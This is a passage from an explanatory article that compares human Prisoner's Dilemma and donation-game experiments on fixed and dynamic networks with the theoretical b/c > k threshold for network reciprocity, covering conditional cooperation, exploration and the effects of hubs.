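Small groups raise the threshold further. For donation games on regular graphs, the exact threshold from Allen and colleagues is k(N − 2)/(N − 2k).

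| Experiment | b/c | k | Players per group | Threshold for that group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | 6 | 2 | about 8 | about 3 |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 4 and 6 | 2 | about 24 | 2.2 |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 6 | 4 | about 24 | 5.5 |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 6 | 6 | about 24 | 10.9 |

The treatments that Rand and colleagues expected to support cooperation still have b/c above the threshold, but the one with four neighbours exceeds it only narrowly. Exploration also raises the threshold, because a cooperator who defects without warning breaks up a cluster. In the favourable online treatments, 5.1% of cooperators did this. From that rate, Rand and colleagues calculate that cooperation in large populations needs b/c above 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four. Small groups and exploration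 together could push the threshold for four neighbours above 6, so the two-neighbour rings provide the clearer test.

The online experiment also tested whether a high benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, was enough by itself to sustain cooperation. Rand and colleagues found more cooperation in the last round when b/c exceeded k, the number of neighbours, even after controlling for b/c. Reshuffling the players made cooperation decline even at favourable payoffs.

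Two experiments met the condition and still found no stable cooperation. Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel used b/c = 5 with four neighbours, but did not tell players the payoffs, which may have led them to explore more. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' grid also gave each player four neighbours, below the limit of 5.67. Rand and colleagues object that this experiment ran each network only once, and that its high-school students may experiment more than older players.

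That objection does not remove the conflict with the theory. For these payoffs and k = 4, the replicator equation on graphs predicts a stable share of 83% cooperators under death-birth updating. Among the 625 players on the grid, the share fell to about 30%, the same as with reshuffling. Under the Fermi rule, the equation predicts that defectors win whether or not the network is fixed. The lack of a network effect fits the Fermi rule better than death-birth updating, although neither rule predicts that about 30% of players would still cooperate.

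Under the Fermi rule and weak selection, clustering never favors cooperation in the donation game, whatever b/c is. If people followed that rule, fixed rings should not have helped cooperation in the experiments by Rand and colleagues, but they did. The results agreed with the b/c > k rule, but that does not establish that people use death-birth updating, because the experiments measured group outcomes and did not fit a copying rule to individual decisions.

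Their payoff data also fit poorly with the idea that people imitated success. When b/c exceeded k, the share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours was only about 14 percentage points higher than among a defector's. Copying neighbours regardless of payoff would produce a gap of 33 points on a large graph where each person has four neighbours, and a gap that grows over time on a ring where each has two. The observed clustering was too weak to offset the cost of cooperating. Defectors earned about 7 points more per round than cooperators in games where cooperating cost 20 or 40 points, though the difference was not statistically significant. Cooperation held steady although cooperators did not earn more on average, so something besides imitation of success probably supported it.

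### Responding to neighbours' cooperation

Grujić and colleagues identified a different pattern in 2010, which they call moody conditional cooperation. Players who have just cooperated are more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours also cooperated. Players who have just defected respond weakly to their neighbours, or become less likely to cooperate when more neighbours do. In the first part of the experiment, 125 of the 169 players followed this pattern, and 41 of the other 44 defected more than two-thirds of the time. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern on both of their networks.

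The rule that the 2012 reanalysis fitted to the small grids shows why a network then matters so little. After cooperating, a player cooperates again with probability 0.20 + 0.35y, where y is the share of its neighbours who cooperated. After defecting, it cooperates with probability 0.22 − 0.08y. In a large well-mixed population y equals x, the overall share of cooperators, so the next round's share is

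x(0.20 + 0.35x) + (1 − x)(0.22 − 0.08x).

This equals x at about 22%, close to the levels in the grid experiments. Clustering raises y for cooperators and lowers it for defectors, but a 14-point gap would raise the stable share by only about one percentage point. The rule does not involve payoffs or copying, so neither the replicator equation nor its version for graphs describes it.

In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a model that mixes moody conditional cooperators with constant cooperators and defectors. The model predicted the same level of cooperation in a well-mixed population and on networks with very different structures, and the large experiment later agreed with this prediction. The model does not explain the slow decline in cooperation during play, which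 the experimenters attribute to conditional cooperators gradually turning into defectors.

Such a fitted rule describes behaviour at one set of payoffs, and people may respond differently at others. In the online rings, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 14.1% of the time when b/c was at most k and 5.1% of the time when b/c was greater than k. Rand and colleagues suggest that the very high exploration in the earlier student groups may have been a reasonable response to a game that didn't favour cooperation.

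Rand and colleagues also mention that conditional cooperation could produce the b/c > k rule without imitation. Cooperating costs ck in total, and each cooperating neighbour returns b, so if b/c > k, a cooperator with just one cooperating neighbour does better than if everyone had defected. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would therefore continue under exactly this condition.

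Reciprocity between fixed neighbours also gives a threshold for cooperation that rises with the number of neighbours. Fixed neighbours let clusters form, but they also let players reward and punish the same people from round to round, and reshuffling removes both. When Grujić and colleagues returned players to fixed positions after the reshuffled control, cooperation started at 32%, up from about 20% just before. No clusters could have formed yet, so players probably expected their neighbours to respond to them. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) models players who reciprocate and choose by predicting their future payoffs. In this model, cooperation takes over if its return exceeds a threshold that rises with the average number of neighbours. Finding a higher threshold on denser networks therefore doesn't favour the theory based on copying over one based on reciprocity.

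Rand and colleagues point out that repeated play is not enough by itself, because cooperation also declined in the fixed networks with low b/c. *Fast deliberation is related to unconditional behaviour in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma experiments* reports that people reciprocated with a single fixed partner but tended to defect unconditionally in network games. Players who must choose one action towards all neighbours cannot punish a defector without also punishing every neighbouring cooperator. This problem grows with k, which would also make cooperation harder to sustain on denser networks.

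### Short games and strong selection

The rules for sparse graphs assume weak selection, and Traulsen and colleagues warn that their selection strength β is too high for such results to apply reliably. At that β, selection would act within a few rounds, but the theory assumes that clusters settle long before the strategies' shares change.

The theory also concerns the outcome of very long play, but the experiments lasted 15 to 60 rounds per treatment, far fewer than large simulated populations need to settle. Helbing and Yu (2010), in *The Future of Social Experimenting*, conclude from the student experiment that exploration prevents neighbourhoods from supporting cooperation within the time an experiment can last. The 2012 reanalysis ran simulations with the fitted rules on 4 × 4 and 100 × 100 grids. At both sizes, a fixed structure mattered only under unconditional imitation with no exploration.

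Cooperation on the rings stayed level through 50 rounds in the laboratory and over the last seven of the 15 online rounds. Neither run was long enough to tell a stable state from a slow decline like the one in the high-school experiment, where cooperation was still falling gradually after a quick initial drop.

In both experiments with single large grids, the same people played the fixed treatment first and the reshuffled control second, after they had learned to expect defection. The low starting level of cooperation in the control may therefore reflect experience as well as reshuffling. The experiments with small student grids and rings avoided this problem by using different people in each treatment.

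### Hubs and changing links

The experiment with hubs tested the claim from simulations that scale-free networks favour cooperation. It found no such effect, but it did not fully test the simulated mechanism. Players saw payoffs divided by the number of neighbours, which removes the advantage hubs have when others copy total payoffs. The network also had too few hubs for a reliable estimate of how they behaved. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* questions whether people should copy hubs at all, since someone with three neighbours learns little from the success of someone with sixteen.

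Who occupies a network's hubs may matter more than whether the network has hubs. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* tests this with ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The experimenters identified responders with strong preferences for fairness, then placed them at well-connected positions, which made proposers' offers fairer across the network.

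Networks that players can change have a clearer effect on cooperation. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation stayed high when people could update their links frequently and declined when they could do so only rarely. The game had b/c = 2 and players had an average of 3.25 neighbours, so fixed links should not have helped. Players broke links with defectors and formed new ones with cooperators. As in Pacheco and colleagues' model of fast linking, cooperators benefited directly from this choice of partners, so cooperation did not need to spread by imitation through a fixed network.
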